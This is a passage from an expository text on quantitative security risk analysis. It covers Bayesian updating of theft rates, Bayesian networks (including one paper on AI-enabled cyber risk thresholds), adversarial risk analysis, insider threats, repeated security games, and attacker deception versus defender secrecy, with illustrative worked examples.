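Winkler and colleagues recommend putting all the available information into the prior, and add that different "uninformative" priors can lead to conflicting recommendations. Informative priors can conflict too. The three in this table all have a mean of 0.10 thefts per year but represent different amounts of evidence. The estimates assume a 30% detection rate.

| Prior | Equivalent record | Fifteen years, no known theft | Fifteen years, one known theft |
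|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(0.1, 1) | 0.1 thefts in 1 year | 0.018 | 0.200 |
| Gamma(1, 10) | 1 theft in 10 years | 0.069 | 0.138 |
| Gamma(10, 100) | 10 thefts in 100 years | 0.096 | 0.105 |

With no known theft, the highest estimate is about five times the lowest. After one known theft, the highest is less than twice the lowest, and the order of the estimates is reversed. The person with the weakest prior lowers their estimate most during the quiet years and raises it most after the theft. Two experts who agree that the rate is about 0.1, but don't say how sure they are, may therefore give opposite advice a few years later.

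### Evidence from other organisations

Other organisations' records are an obvious source for the prior. Training slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use them to estimate how often a reactor loses its outside power supply. The industry prior is Gamma(1.58, 43.96), with a mean of 0.036 events per year. One plant has had one event in 9.2 years, or 0.109 per year. Combining the two gives $2.58/53.16$, or about 0.049 per year. The plant's own record gets a weight of only 17% because it covers 9.2 years, while the prior is equivalent to about 44 years of data.

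Pooling companies' records is riskier for theft because thieves don't choose companies at random, and the one with the most valuable file may get most of the attempts. Suppose ten companies each have fifteen years without a known theft and notice 30% of thefts. If they are all assumed to share one theft rate, the combined record cuts the estimate from 0.10 to 0.018 thefts per company per year. A better model gives each company its own rate and uses the others' records to estimate how much rates vary. The more they vary, the more weight each company should give its own history.

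The records may also all miss the same intrusions. If a new intrusion method gets past the alarms that all ten companies use, ten records with no incidents provide little more evidence about that method than one does. Selection also distorts loss data. Shevchenko and Wüthrich point out that bank loss databases usually leave out the banks that collapsed, and that shared databases typically include only losses above \$1 million.

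### Old years and recent years

The updating formula weights old and recent years equally, so its estimates are misleading if attackers have improved. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) found that the number of data breaches in the United States was fairly stable before 2020 and then rose, across states and levels of severity. A forecast based only on the years before 2020 would have been too low.

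A simple correction multiplies each year's evidence by a factor $\phi$ for every year that has passed since. With $\phi = 0.8$, a record from five years ago counts for about a third as much as a new one. Fifteen quiet years with 30% detection then add only 1.4 years of evidence to the prior, and the company's estimate is 0.087 instead of 0.069. More quiet years will hardly lower the estimate, because even an infinitely long quiet record would add 1.5 years.

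The company should apply this discount factor to its observations but not to the prior. If it also discounts the prior every year, the imagined theft in the prior loses its weight, and the estimate comes to depend only on the years without an observed theft. After fifteen years the estimate would be 0.02, and the company would be more complacent than if it had not discounted at all.

Discounting makes the estimate depend less on old evidence, but it doesn't account for further improvement by attackers. If a company has good reason to expect attackers to keep improving, for example because a new tool automates part of a break-in, it should raise its estimate of $a$ or $s$ directly.

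Recent records have a different fault, because some thefts come to light late. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) found two groups of incidents, one discovered at once and the other much later, so recent counts seemed to fall even though the true rate was rising. The company can allow for this by giving each past year its own detection probability, the chance that a theft in that year would be known by now. If only a tenth of thefts come to light within a year, having no known thefts from last year is about as much evidence as five weeks without a theft when every theft would be detected.

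### When one theft leads to another

The Poisson model assumes that one theft doesn't change the chance of another, but this is often untrue of burglary. Criminologists in several countries have found that a burgled house, and to a lesser extent its neighbours, faces a higher risk of burglary for some weeks afterwards. The burglar now knows the layout and may return for what he left behind, or tell a friend about the house.

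A *self-exciting* model represents this by raising the rate after each incident and letting the increase fade:

$$r(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \kappa\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the background rate, $t_i$ are the times of past thefts, $\kappa$ is the average number of further thefts that each theft directly causes, and $\omega$ sets how quickly the effect fades. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the long-run rate is $\mu/(1 - \kappa)$.

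Suppose, again for illustration, that $\mu$ is 0.1 per year, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and $\omega$ is 4 per year. Immediately after a theft, the rate jumps to 2.1 per year. Three months later it is 0.84, and after a year it is nearly back to normal. The chance of a second theft within three months is 29%, compared with 2.5% if the first theft had no effect. In this model, a detected theft calls for much more protection at once, which the company can later relax, whereas under the Gamma-Poisson model it calls for somewhat more protection for years.

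Repeat burglaries don't prove that one causes the next, because some houses are easy for any burglar to enter and would be burgled repeatedly even if no burglar learnt anything. Timing helps to separate the two explanations. The risk should fade after the last burglary if the burglar's fresh knowledge was responsible, but stay high if the house is vulnerable. The company would need many incidents to make that comparison itself.

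The evidence is weaker for cyberattacks. *Generalized Poisson Difference Autoregressive Processes* (2020) studied daily counts of publicly reported attacks in 2017 and 2018, and found that their day-to-day variation depended on earlier days. But those counts cover many unrelated victims, and bursts of reporting could produce a similar pattern, so they don't show that a company that has just lost a file will soon lose another.

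### Bayesian networks

The formulas so far update one quantity at a time, but one piece of evidence often bears on several. A *Bayesian network* handles this with a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. When someone observes one variable, Bayes' rule updates all the others, including the causes.

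Suppose there is a 30% chance that a capable attacker tries to steal the file this year, and a 40% chance that the attempt succeeds. Staff notice 90% of failed attempts and 30% of successful ones, and there are no false alarms (all figures are illustrative). The chance of a theft is then 12%. A year without an alarm lowers it only slightly, to about 10.5%, with an 87% chance that nobody tried and a 2% chance that an attempt failed unnoticed. If staff noticed 80% of successful thefts, a year without an alarm would lower the chance of a theft to about 3%.

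In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues proposed such networks as a better way to decide when an AI system makes cyberattacks intolerably dangerous. They reviewed AI companies' published thresholds and found many vague terms, such as "meaningful", and cutoffs that classed a model as either risky or safe. A network would instead give a probability, which could change with evidence from tests of AI models, records of real attacks and expert opinion. Like the Gamma(1, 10) prior, an expert's opinion enters as an imaginary data set, which is larger when the expert is more confident.

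Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for *phishing*, the use of deceptive messages to get passwords or other access. Its variables include how well the AI writes and how well email filters work, and its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in automated AI messages, compared with 12% for traditional ones. This figure could help fill in one table in the network, but it doesn't measure how often a click leads to the theft of anything important. The network illustrates the method and doesn't estimate the actual risk.

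Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into the probabilities a network needs. There is also no record of intolerable AI-enabled attacks to check the results against. They suggest partial checks, such as comparing the network's results with those of red-team exercises and seeing whether it would have predicted later incidents. The people maintaining the network would have to review its arrows as well as its probabilities, because a new attack method may need a variable that nobody included.

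Murray and colleagues went further and put numbers into nine networks, one of which covers espionage by the most capable states. In their models, an attack succeeds only if every required step does, so small improvements at each step can greatly raise the overall chance of success. For example, if AI help raises the chance of success at each step of a ten-step attack from 90% to 95%, the chance of completing all ten rises from 35% to 60%. Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of the time increased the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios.

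Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one of the scenarios. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate the experts. The models' estimates of total risk were lower and less uncertain, but that doesn't make them more accurate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and publish them to help experts find where they disagree, which is a realistic use for a network based on so little data.

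### After the defence changes

A record of thefts reflects the defences in place at the time, so *MAGIC* calls for a new assessment after an organisation detects an incident and changes its defences. Shevchenko and Wüthrich let an expert adjust the posterior at that point, and the adjusted posterior then becomes the new prior.

The company with one known theft has a posterior of Gamma(2, 14.5) and an estimated rate of 0.138. Engineers expect a new control to halve the rate, which would give Gamma(2, 29). Since nobody has tested the control against a real thief, the company might also halve the weight of the evidence, which would give Gamma(1, 14.5). The estimate would then be 0.069, the same as before the theft. If the company had kept the old posterior and waited for new data, it would have overestimated the risk for years.

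The new control may also change the share of thefts the company detects. Suppose it halves the theft rate but raises that share from 30% to 90%. Known thefts then rise by half, from 0.041 to 0.062 a year. A manager who judged the control by the number of reported thefts would remove it even though it was working.

Attackers may also change how often they try, so halving $s$ may not halve $r$. The company's estimate of the new rate therefore has to include a guess about how attackers will react.

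### When an update should change spending

A new estimate should change the budget only if it changes which option is best. Suppose a control costs $c$ per year and prevents a fraction $f$ of thefts. If $r$ is the yearly theft rate and $L$ is the average loss per theft, the control is worth buying on average when $f r L > c$, or equivalently when $r$ exceeds $c/(fL)$.

If the control costs \$1.1 million per year and prevents half of all thefts, and each theft costs \$20 million, the break-even rate is 0.11 thefts per year. The company's prior of 0.10 is slightly too low to justify the purchase, and fifteen years without a detected theft would lower the estimate further. If the company instead detects one theft in that time, the estimate rises to 0.138 if it notices 30% of thefts, which justifies the purchase, but falls to 0.080 if it notices every theft, which does not. Because the decision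 depends on the detection rate, a red-team test of the alarms may be more useful to this company than another year of waiting.

With a much larger loss, the estimate hardly matters for this decision. If a theft would cost \$1 billion, the break-even rate is 0.0022. If the company starts from the same prior and notices 30% of thefts, it would need nearly 1,500 years without noticing one before its estimate fell that low. It should buy the control now and use its data for closer decisions, such as which of two expensive controls to add next.

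The break-even rule treats the theft rate as independent of the decision, apart from the fraction $f$. This can miss the effect of a defence on the attacker's incentive to attack, as an example in *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (Wang and Neil, 2021) shows. Defending an asset costs 100 and lowers an attack's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2. A successful attack costs the defender 200. An attack costs the attacker 100 and brings him 200 if it succeeds, so he expects to gain 60 by attacking an undefended asset and lose 60 by attacking a defended one.

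Suppose the defender isn't sure that any such attacker exists. If he would attack regardless of her defences, defending would save her 120 when he exists, and she should pay for it only if the chance he exists is above 83%. But he can see the defence and would stay away, so defending saves her 160, and she should pay once the chance is above 62.5%. If the chance is 70%, a defender who assumed he would attack regardless would leave the asset undefended, and he would attack if he exists.

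## Planning against an attacker who is also learning

Wang and Neil's defender knew what an attack would cost the attacker and what he would gain from it, and was unsure only whether there was an attacker. Most defenders also have to guess the attacker's costs, aims and beliefs. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) sets out a framework that combines statistical risk analysis with game theory to turn such guesses into a forecast. The defender works through the attacker's decision from his point of view, using a probability distribution for each number she doesn't know. This gives her a probability for each action he might take, and she then chooses the action that is best for her on average.

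Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, divide the defender's uncertainty into three parts. The first is luck, which can affect the outcome even when both sides' choices are known, and it is the only part that conventional risk analysis deals with. The second is the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs. The third is how he makes decisions, since he might calculate an equilibrium, follow a habit or choose at random.

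### Simulating the attacker's choice

In a *defend-attack* sequence, the defender acts first, and the attacker sees her choice before deciding whether to attack. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues work through a case in which the defender chooses whether to install a defence and the attacker chooses whether to attack. If an attack costs him $c$, success brings him $b$, and he cares only about his average profit, he attacks when he thinks his chance of success, $\pi$, is above $u = c/b$.

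The defender knows neither $u$ nor $\pi$, so she gives each a distribution. In the example, $u$ is more likely to be low than high and has a mean of 1/3. The attacker's estimate $\pi$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1 if she leaves the asset undefended, and anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4 if she defends it. A computer draws a million pairs of values, and the simulated attacker strikes whenever $\pi$ is larger than $u$. He strikes in 92% of the draws without the defence and 43% with it. These results can be checked by hand, because the chance that $u$ is below $\pi$ is $1 - (1 - \pi)^2$, which averages 0.917 over the first range and 0.43 over the second.

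To choose, the defender also needs her own estimate of an attack's chance of success, which may differ from the attacker's. Suppose she puts it at 0.7 without the defence and 0.25 with it, and a successful theft would cost her 100 (illustrative figures). Her expected loss is $0.917 \times 0.7 \times 100 = 64.2$ without the defence and 10.8 with it, so she should buy the defence if it costs less than 53.4. If she ignored deterrence, as in Wang and Neil's example, she would value the defence at only 41.3.

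She would make the opposite mistake if she replaced each distribution with its mean. An attacker who needs a 33% chance of success but thinks he has 25% never attacks, so the defence would seem to prevent every theft and be worth 70. She would then buy it at a price of 60, even though it saves less than that.

Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues also consider a user who must connect to a website. She can pay €150,000 for a safe route, use a cheap but dangerous one, or use the dangerous one with a €50,000 security key. In the simulation, the chance of attack on the dangerous route is 66% without the key and 23% with it. Scored to reflect her dislike of large losses, the three options come to −89, −107 and −28, so she should buy the key. She doesn't need a precise forecast, because with the other numbers unchanged, the key remains her best option until the chance of attack with it passes 79%.

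Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that breaking the question of how likely an attack is into parts gives a more precise answer than asking an expert directly, but their comparison doesn't show that the resulting forecasts are more accurate. The direct estimate had a variance of about 0.056, while the simulated one had a variance of about 0.00002. The second figure is what 10,000 random draws produce by chance when the probability of attack is 2/3, since $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} / 10{,}000$ is about 0.00002. More draws would shrink it further without adding any information about the attacker. They planned behavioural experiments to test the idea.

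### Including the response

Defenders can often limit the damage after an attack. In a *defend-attack-defend* sequence, the defender chooses preventive measures, the attacker sees them and decides what to do, and the defender then responds to the outcome. She solves the problem backwards by first working out her best response to each possible outcome, then simulating the attacker's choice under each preventive measure, and finally choosing the measure.

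Suppose the defender in the first example can respond to a successful theft. Responding costs 10, cuts her loss from 100 to 50, and halves the thief's gain (these figures are also illustrative). She would respond, since a total cost of 60 is better than 100. If the thief expects this, he needs twice the chance of success to make an attack worthwhile. The table assumes that the preventive defence costs 30.

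| Plan | Chance of attack | Expected loss from theft | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 92% | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| Prevention only | 43% | 10.8 | 40.8 |
| Response only | 60% | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| Both | 23% | 3.5 | 33.5 |

She should buy the preventive defence only if she has no way to respond to a theft. A response reduces the loss that prevention could avert, so prevention is no longer worth spending the 30. An analyst who left the response out of the model would therefore overspend on prevention. The result would change if the response did little good, as it might if the thief had already copied a stolen file elsewhere.

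*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies the same method to a company's choice of security controls and insurance. Its case study is a Spanish document-management firm with 60 staff and 90 computers. The model treats fires and computer viruses as chance events, but it simulates a competitor's decision about whether to try to knock the firm's service offline.

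### Insiders

Employees who steal from their employer usually know what security measures are in place, and the employer usually investigates afterwards. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, therefore use a defend-attack-defend sequence. The first of their two models includes whether the organisation identifies the insider, and the second adds the organisation's culture.

An organisation that discovers a leak can tighten its rules, but unless it identifies the person responsible, he still works there and may find another way to leak. Suppose, for illustration, that an insider leaks once a year, causing a loss of 20 each time, until the organisation identifies him. If each leak gives a 25% chance of identifying him, the organisation should expect four leaks and a total loss of 80. Raising that chance to 50% halves the expected loss, even though it doesn't make any single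 leak harder.

Culture matters because security measures affect honest employees too. Joshi and colleagues warn that staff who feel distrusted may ignore or work around procedures, which makes an insider's attack more likely to succeed. If resentment of the monitoring in the example turned a second employee into a leaker, the expected cost would return to 80.

An organisation that uses these models has to estimate most of the probabilities by judgement. Joshi and colleagues note that little data on insider attacks is available, and that many organisations don't report attacks unless the law requires it. The organisation can use the models to see which assumptions a decision depends on, but not to replace the missing data.

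### The dispute over shared beliefs

Game theorists usually handle uncertainty about an opponent with a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*. Each player has a private type, and each type's plan is a best response to the other side's plans. The standard version assumes a *common prior*, meaning that both sides start with the same probabilities for every type, both know this, and each knows that the other knows it. Adversarial risk analysis instead uses only the defender's beliefs.

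Banks and colleagues show that the two methods lead to the same choice in a defend-attack sequence. The attacker sees the defence, so he doesn't need to guess what the defender believes. Each simulated attacker in the defender's analysis corresponds to one type in the game, and his share of the simulations corresponds to that type's prior probability. The store owner who faced either a thief or a spy was in effect already doing adversarial risk analysis. In such cases, the method adds a procedure for deciding which types to include and how likely each one is.

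The methods can give different answers when neither side sees the other's choice. Banks and colleagues think a common prior is unrealistic in security, where opponents hide what they know. They also argue that equilibrium analysis tends to be pessimistic and expensive because it assumes a ruthless, perfectly calculating opponent. A game may also, they note, have several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them. They concede that none of these criticisms is decisive.

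A good argument for equilibrium is that a forecast of the attacker's behaviour is only useful while he behaves that way, and he may change once he works out what the defender is doing. Suppose the store owner and the thief choose at the same time. A thief who ignores the guard goes to store A, where the stock is worth more. An owner who expects this guards A. A thief who expects the guard at A goes to B, an owner who foresees this guards B, and a thief who foresees that goes back to A, so the reasoning could go on for ever.

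The owner can end this chain of reasoning by assigning a probability to each number of steps the thief might take. Suppose, for illustration, that she gives 50% to no reasoning about her at all, 30% to one step and 20% to two. He goes to A if he takes zero or two steps, so the probability that he goes there is 0.7. Guarding A gives an expected loss of $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$, while guarding B gives $0.7 \times 10 = 7$. She should guard A unless the chance that he goes there is below 2/7, so she can be quite wrong about his reasoning and still make the right choice.

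But this plan puts the guard at A every night. Once the thief notices, he goes to B and she loses 4 each time. If she instead chooses the guard's site at random each night, with probability 0.714 for A and 0.286 for B, she expects to lose 2.86 wherever the thief goes. This random plan is safer if he has learned how she places the guard, though the forecast-based plan does better if he behaves as she expects.

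Analysts who use adversarial risk analysis must still decide how many levels of reasoning to include. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond the second level, where a player assumes that the opponent is planning against someone who doesn't plan at all. An intelligence service that can pay analysts to think further ahead may go beyond that level. Banks and colleagues prefer to stop where the defender runs out of information and use a vague distribution after that. The defender can also combine several kinds of opponent in one forecast, an approach that Rios Insua, Banks and Rios (2016) develop in *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis*.

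Adversarial risk analysis may also need fewer inputs than a Bayesian game. For a simultaneous game with $n$ players, Joshi and colleagues count $n - 1$ distributions for adversarial risk analysis and $n(n - 1)$ for the Bayesian game, or 9 and 90 with ten players. This count understates what the method needs, because forecasting even one opponent who thinks two steps ahead requires further distributions for what he wants, what he believes, and what he thinks the defender wants and believes.

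### Repeated play against a learner

In 2020, Banks and colleagues listed repeated play among the open problems. The defender learns something about the attacker from each attack, so she should be able to update her distributions. They also noted that the calculations are demanding, and that few researchers had studied how to support a single decision-maker who learns by trial and error while facing opponents.

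The simplest way for the defender to learn is to count the attacker's past choices and treat her prior as a few additional earlier choices, as the company did when it updated its theft estimates. If both players forecast by counting and respond to their forecasts, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions, though this may take a very large number of rounds. This is another reason to use equilibrium analysis in long contests. In a short contest, a defender who counts is assuming that the attacker's habits are fixed, when he may be changing them in response to her.

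*A behavioral approach to repeated Bayesian security games* (Caballero, Cooley and colleagues, 2024) models an attacker who is *boundedly rational*, making sensible but imperfect choices. He learns by experience-weighted attraction, in which options gain or lose appeal according to the payoffs they gave or would have given. The defender doesn't know exactly how he learns. Following adversarial risk analysis, she describes her uncertainty with probabilities and uses Bayesian reasoning to plan.

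Caballero and colleagues use this reasoning to break the repeated game into *multi-armed bandit* problems. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about each machine only by playing it. A defender choosing among guard plans has a similar problem, except that an attacker who learns can change how well each plan works.

Working out the best choice for every possible future quickly becomes impractical, so Caballero and colleagues propose a family of *cost-function approximation* policies. Such a policy generally solves an easier problem for the current round, with the cost function adjusted to allow for later rounds. For example, a planner might give a small bonus to options with uncertain results, because trying them could improve later decisions, and use simulation to tune the size of the bonus.

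Extensive computational tests on a defence-related case study supported the approach. They suggest that a defender can plan against this sort of learner without knowing his exact learning rule. The tests can't show whether real thieves learn this way, or how the policies would perform against a thief who doesn't.

Estimating how a thief learns may take many observations. In the earlier example, the guard caught a thief at store A while store B was unguarded. With the illustrative values used there, he goes to B next time with probability 73% if he learns only from his own results, and 86% if he also considers the theft he could have committed at B. If the owner initially thinks these two explanations equally likely, seeing him go to B raises the probability of the second only to 54%. If the second is true, she would need about 64 observations of this kind, on average, for the evidence to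 favour it by twenty to one.

Kellachow (2025), in *Practical Estimation of Action-Generation Mechanisms in Repeated Games*, works on this estimation problem by using an opponent's past choices to update the parameters of the same learning model. *Adversarial Online Learning with Variable Plays in the Pursuit-Evasion Game* (2021) models an attacker and a defender who both learn over repeated rounds. It avoids the estimation problem because its equilibrium depends only on the attacker using a no-regret method, whichever one that is. The defender then needs to know less about him, but a no-regret guarantee describes his average performance over a long contest and gives little information about his first few attacks.

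Modelling the individual attacker may be worthwhile when there is enough data. The slides of *Big Game Theory Hunting* summarise work by Veksler and Buchler on 200 consecutive security games. Fixed defences prevented 10% to 25% of attacks, a game-theoretic strategy 50%, and a random one 49.6%. A defence that modelled how the attacker learnt prevented 61% to 77%. The attackers were simulated, which probably favours this last defence, since a simulated learner is easier to predict than a person.

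### Stopping today's attack or preparing for the next

A defender may learn nothing about the attacker from the plan that best protects an asset tonight. Suppose the same intruder, or the group behind him, comes to the owner's two stores every night, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that he is the spy rather than the thief. The payoffs are the earlier illustrative ones, and store B receives new customer records each day. As before, only the anti-spy plan would show her which he is, because under that plan the thief goes to store A and the spy stays away.

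The anti-spy plan would reveal who he is, but its expected loss tonight is 7.20, which is 2.45 more than the anti-thief plan's 4.75. From tomorrow she can use the right plan for him, which lowers her expected loss from 4.75 to 2.25 a night. That reduction makes up for tonight's extra loss after one more night, and after ten more nights she is 22.55 better off. If he were coming only once, the anti-thief plan would be better.

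The defender's actions also teach the attacker. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a company finds an intruder in its network copying minor files, which loses it 5 a day. If the company throws him out at once, he learns that his tools set off an alarm and returns with new ones, with a 50% chance of getting in unnoticed and doing damage worth 60. If it watches him for two days first, it learns enough about his methods to cut that chance to 20%. The expected loss is 30 if it throws him out now and $10 + 12 = 22$ if it watches him first.

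Watching the attacker for two days saves 8 if nothing worse happens in that time. If there is more than an 8% chance that he will reach a file worth 100 during those two days, the company should throw him out at once. For a file worth 10,000, the threshold is 0.08%.

A defender may also want to limit what the attacker learns. *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior* considers *honeypots*, which are decoy computers that look valuable. An attacker can learn to avoid a fixed arrangement of decoys, but a defender who can predict how he learns should be able to vary the arrangement so that he takes longer to work it out. She has the same concern when she has private information. If she knows that one store holds the jewels and guards it more heavily every night, the attacker can eventually tell from the guards where the jewels are. Conitzer, Deng and Dughmi study infinitely repeated games of this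 kind in *Bayesian Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Persistent State, with Application to Security Games*. When chance determines the hidden fact, the repeated game is equivalent to a single game in which the informed side first chooses how much to reveal publicly, so deciding how to use the information also means deciding how much of it to reveal.

All these calculations assume that the attacker isn't trying to influence what the defender learns. The spy in the owner's test could break into store A on the first night, as a thief would. He would lose 1 on average, because the guard might catch him and he has no use for the stock. The owner would conclude that he was the thief and switch to the anti-thief plan, under which the spy could expect to gain about 10.6 at B every night. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019) study attackers who manipulate attack data in this way in *Deception in Finitely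 Repeated Security Games*. A defender who gives up some payoff to get information has to consider whether the attacker would benefit from falsifying it.

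## Deception, secrecy and disclosure

The spy in the last example burgled a store he had no interest in so that the owner would take him for the thief. The owner can guard against this by allowing for such deception when she estimates the chance that she faces a spy. Suppose she starts at 25% (the stores' figures are illustrative throughout), uses the anti-spy plan for a night, and finds that someone has tried to rob store A. If she assumes that only the thief would do that, her estimate falls to zero and she switches to the anti-thief plan. If she thinks a spy would fake such a burglary 80% of the time, her estimate falls only to $0.2/(0.2 + 0.75)$, or 21%, which is still above her 18% threshold, so she keeps the anti-spy plan.

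### Imitating another attacker

A defender can learn an attacker's payoffs by trying different plans and seeing which target he attacks under each. Gan and colleagues showed that the attacker can exploit this by choosing targets as if he had different payoffs. He can exploit the no-regret methods in the same way.

Against an ordinary thief, the owner's best plan covers store A with probability 0.625 and store B with probability 0.375. The thief goes to B and expects to gain 0.625. If he acts as though capture carried no penalty, and the owner switches to the best plan against that kind of thief, she covers A with probability 0.714 and B with probability 0.286. His true expected gain at B then rises to 1.43, and the owner's expected loss rises from 2.5 to 2.86.

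That plan is her maximin plan, which gives her the best worst-case outcome, and she could have calculated it from her own payoffs without studying the thief. Gan and colleagues proved that an attacker can do no better than to lead the defender to this plan, usually by pretending the game is zero-sum. In their example, the pretence doubles both the attacker's expected gain, from 0.75 to 1.5, and the defender's expected loss, from 0.25 to 0.5.

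The proposed remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to a *policy*, a rule that sets which plan she will use in response to whatever she learns. Suppose she commits to covering A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30 if the thief seems fearless. A thief who really didn't mind capture would go to A, where he could expect 3.0, compared with 2.8 at B. A thief who is only pretending must also go to A to keep up the act, and there he expects to lose 0.5. He does better by behaving naturally, which gives him 0.625. Against a thief who really is fearless, the policy raises the defender's expected loss only slightly, from 2.86 to 3.0.

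Gan and colleagues score a policy by dividing the defender's payoff by what she would get against an honest attacker, and taking the lowest ratio across all attacker types. For a finite list of types, they found a fast way to calculate the best policy, under which no type gains by pretending. When the list is infinite or unknown, they suggest a simpler rule. If several targets attract the attacker equally, the defender randomly chooses which one to make slightly more attractive, favouring those where she loses less. An imitator then can't count on getting the target he wants.

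Gan and colleagues tested the best policy and the simpler rule on randomly generated games. When the possible types included a zero-sum attacker, whose interests are exactly opposed to the defender's, the best policy did much better than ignoring manipulation, and sometimes gave the defender nearly as much as she would have got against an honest attacker. The simpler rule usually did better than ignoring manipulation but worse than the best policy. When no zero-sum type was possible, ignoring manipulation reduced the defender's payoff very little. She therefore needs the policy mainly if she could believe that she faces a zero-sum attacker, which Gan and colleagues consider a natural belief in security.

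The remedy works only while the attacker has to keep pretending. Gan and colleagues assume that he does, because a change in behaviour would reveal the deception. But a thief who wants only one more theft won't care if the owner then knows who he is, so he can stop pretending and go to B, where he expects to gain 1.3 under the policy's adjusted plan.

### What deception costs the attacker

To mislead a defender, an attacker has to make attacks that he would otherwise avoid. Suppose the owner tries coverages of 0.65 at A and 0.35 at B, so that the thief can expect to gain 0.25 at A and 0.85 at B. A fearless thief would choose A, so a thief pretending to be fearless must also attack A and give up 0.6. Over ten such attacks he would lose 6. Once the owner believed him, he would gain about 0.8 more per night than before and make up the loss in eight nights.

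Nguyen and Sinha (2022), in *The Art of Manipulation*, calculated the attacker's best deception over several rounds. In each round the defender fits a behavioural model (quantal response, SUQR or SHARP) to all the attacks so far and plans her patrols accordingly. The attacker calculates perfectly but pretends to make mistakes. He makes up to 50 attacks per round, and weighs his immediate loss from each one against its effect on later patrols.

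In games with 12 targets and four rounds, a deceptive attacker who correctly assumed that the defender used quantal response earned an average of 1.03 per round. He earned 0.41 if she was actually using SUQR and 0.20 if she was using SHARP. Without deception he earned 0.03, but in those games both sides played the strong Stackelberg equilibrium and the defender didn't learn from attacks. The gap between 0.03 and 1.03 therefore includes the harm she does herself by treating a perfectly rational attacker as error-prone, as well as the harm from his deception.

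Deception didn't always help the attacker. An attacker who prepared for SHARP, the most complex model, did worse than an honest one when the defender used quantal response. The average gain from deception per round was also smaller over eight rounds than over four. Deception sacrifices some immediate reward in every round, and a misleading attack near the end has few later patrols to influence. These results give a defender reason to keep her learning method secret even if she publishes her patrol odds, although an attacker who guessed the method wrongly usually still gained.

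A thief who needs to succeed only once has less reason to mislead defenders with a series of deliberately poor attacks, because each one could get him arrested or expose his tools. He may have safer ways to mislead them, such as setting off alarms at a site he doesn't plan to rob.

### What protection gives away

Defenders also reveal information through visible protection. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studied a defender who knows better than the attacker how vulnerable her sites are. Extra protection at a weak site lowers the expected loss from an attack there, but attackers may also infer from it that the site is weak.

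Suppose an owner has two warehouses with identical contents, and only she knows which one has a faulty lock. Break-ins succeed 60% of the time at the faulty warehouse and 20% at the sound one, and a visible guard lowers either rate by ten percentage points. If she always guards the faulty warehouse, thieves who know this will go wherever they see the guard and succeed 50% of the time. If she places the guard by tossing a coin, thieves learn nothing from where he stands. They go to the unguarded warehouse and succeed 40% of the time, so she does better by ignoring what she knows about the lock.

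The answer changes if the guard halves the chance of success at either site. Guarding the faulty warehouse then leaves thieves with a 30% chance there, while tossing a coin still gives them 40%. Powell's general result is similar. When weak sites are no easier to improve than strong ones, secrecy generally matters more, and the defender allocates protection the same way however vulnerable the sites are. When weak sites are easier to improve, revealing them may be worthwhile.

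The owner in this example also has to follow the coin. If thieves trust it and avoid the guard, she will be tempted to ignore it and post him at the faulty lock, so that they go to the sound warehouse. Once they notice, she will again lose half the time. Protection can similarly reveal where the valuables are, as it did at the store that held the jewels.

Visible protection can hurt the defender even when it reveals no secret. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, found that a defender sometimes prefers to leave a location more vulnerable even if she could make it safer for free. Suppose the owner of the two stores can get a free device that raises coverage at B from 0.375 to 0.5. If the thief can see it, he moves to A, and her expected loss rises from 2.5 to 3.75. If she hides it, he still goes to B, and her expected loss falls to 2. She should therefore refuse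 the device if it would be visible and accept it if she can hide it, at least until thieves find out about it.

### Truth, silence and lies

In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) model a defender who can tell the truth about her defences, say nothing or lie, over two or more periods. In each period she pays either for patrols, which protect her only in that period, or for lasting defences such as walls, which are weaker at first but keep part of their effect in later periods. The attacker doesn't know which of two types of defender he faces. He revises his estimate after hearing what she says and, in some versions, after seeing how an attack turns out. Silence and lies cost her more than the truth, so she uses them only if they benefit her.

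In one of their examples, the target is worth 20 to the attacker. He would succeed a third of the time against patrols and half the time against new walls. There is a 90% chance that the defender finds patrols cheap and a 10% chance that she finds them expensive. A defender of the second type builds walls and claims to have patrols. An attacker who hears the claim expects to win

$$0.9 \times \frac{20}{3} + 0.1 \times \frac{20}{2} = 7,$$

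so he stays away if an attack costs him 8, although he would attack if he knew about the walls. The lie works because most defenders who make the same claim are honest.

Deception also works only within a narrow range of attack costs. If an attack costs 6, the attacker attacks whatever the defender says, and if it costs 10, he never attacks. At a cost of 9, she can keep up the lie for both periods, as long as he doesn't find out what she built. If he can see the previous period's defences, a lie lasts one period at most.

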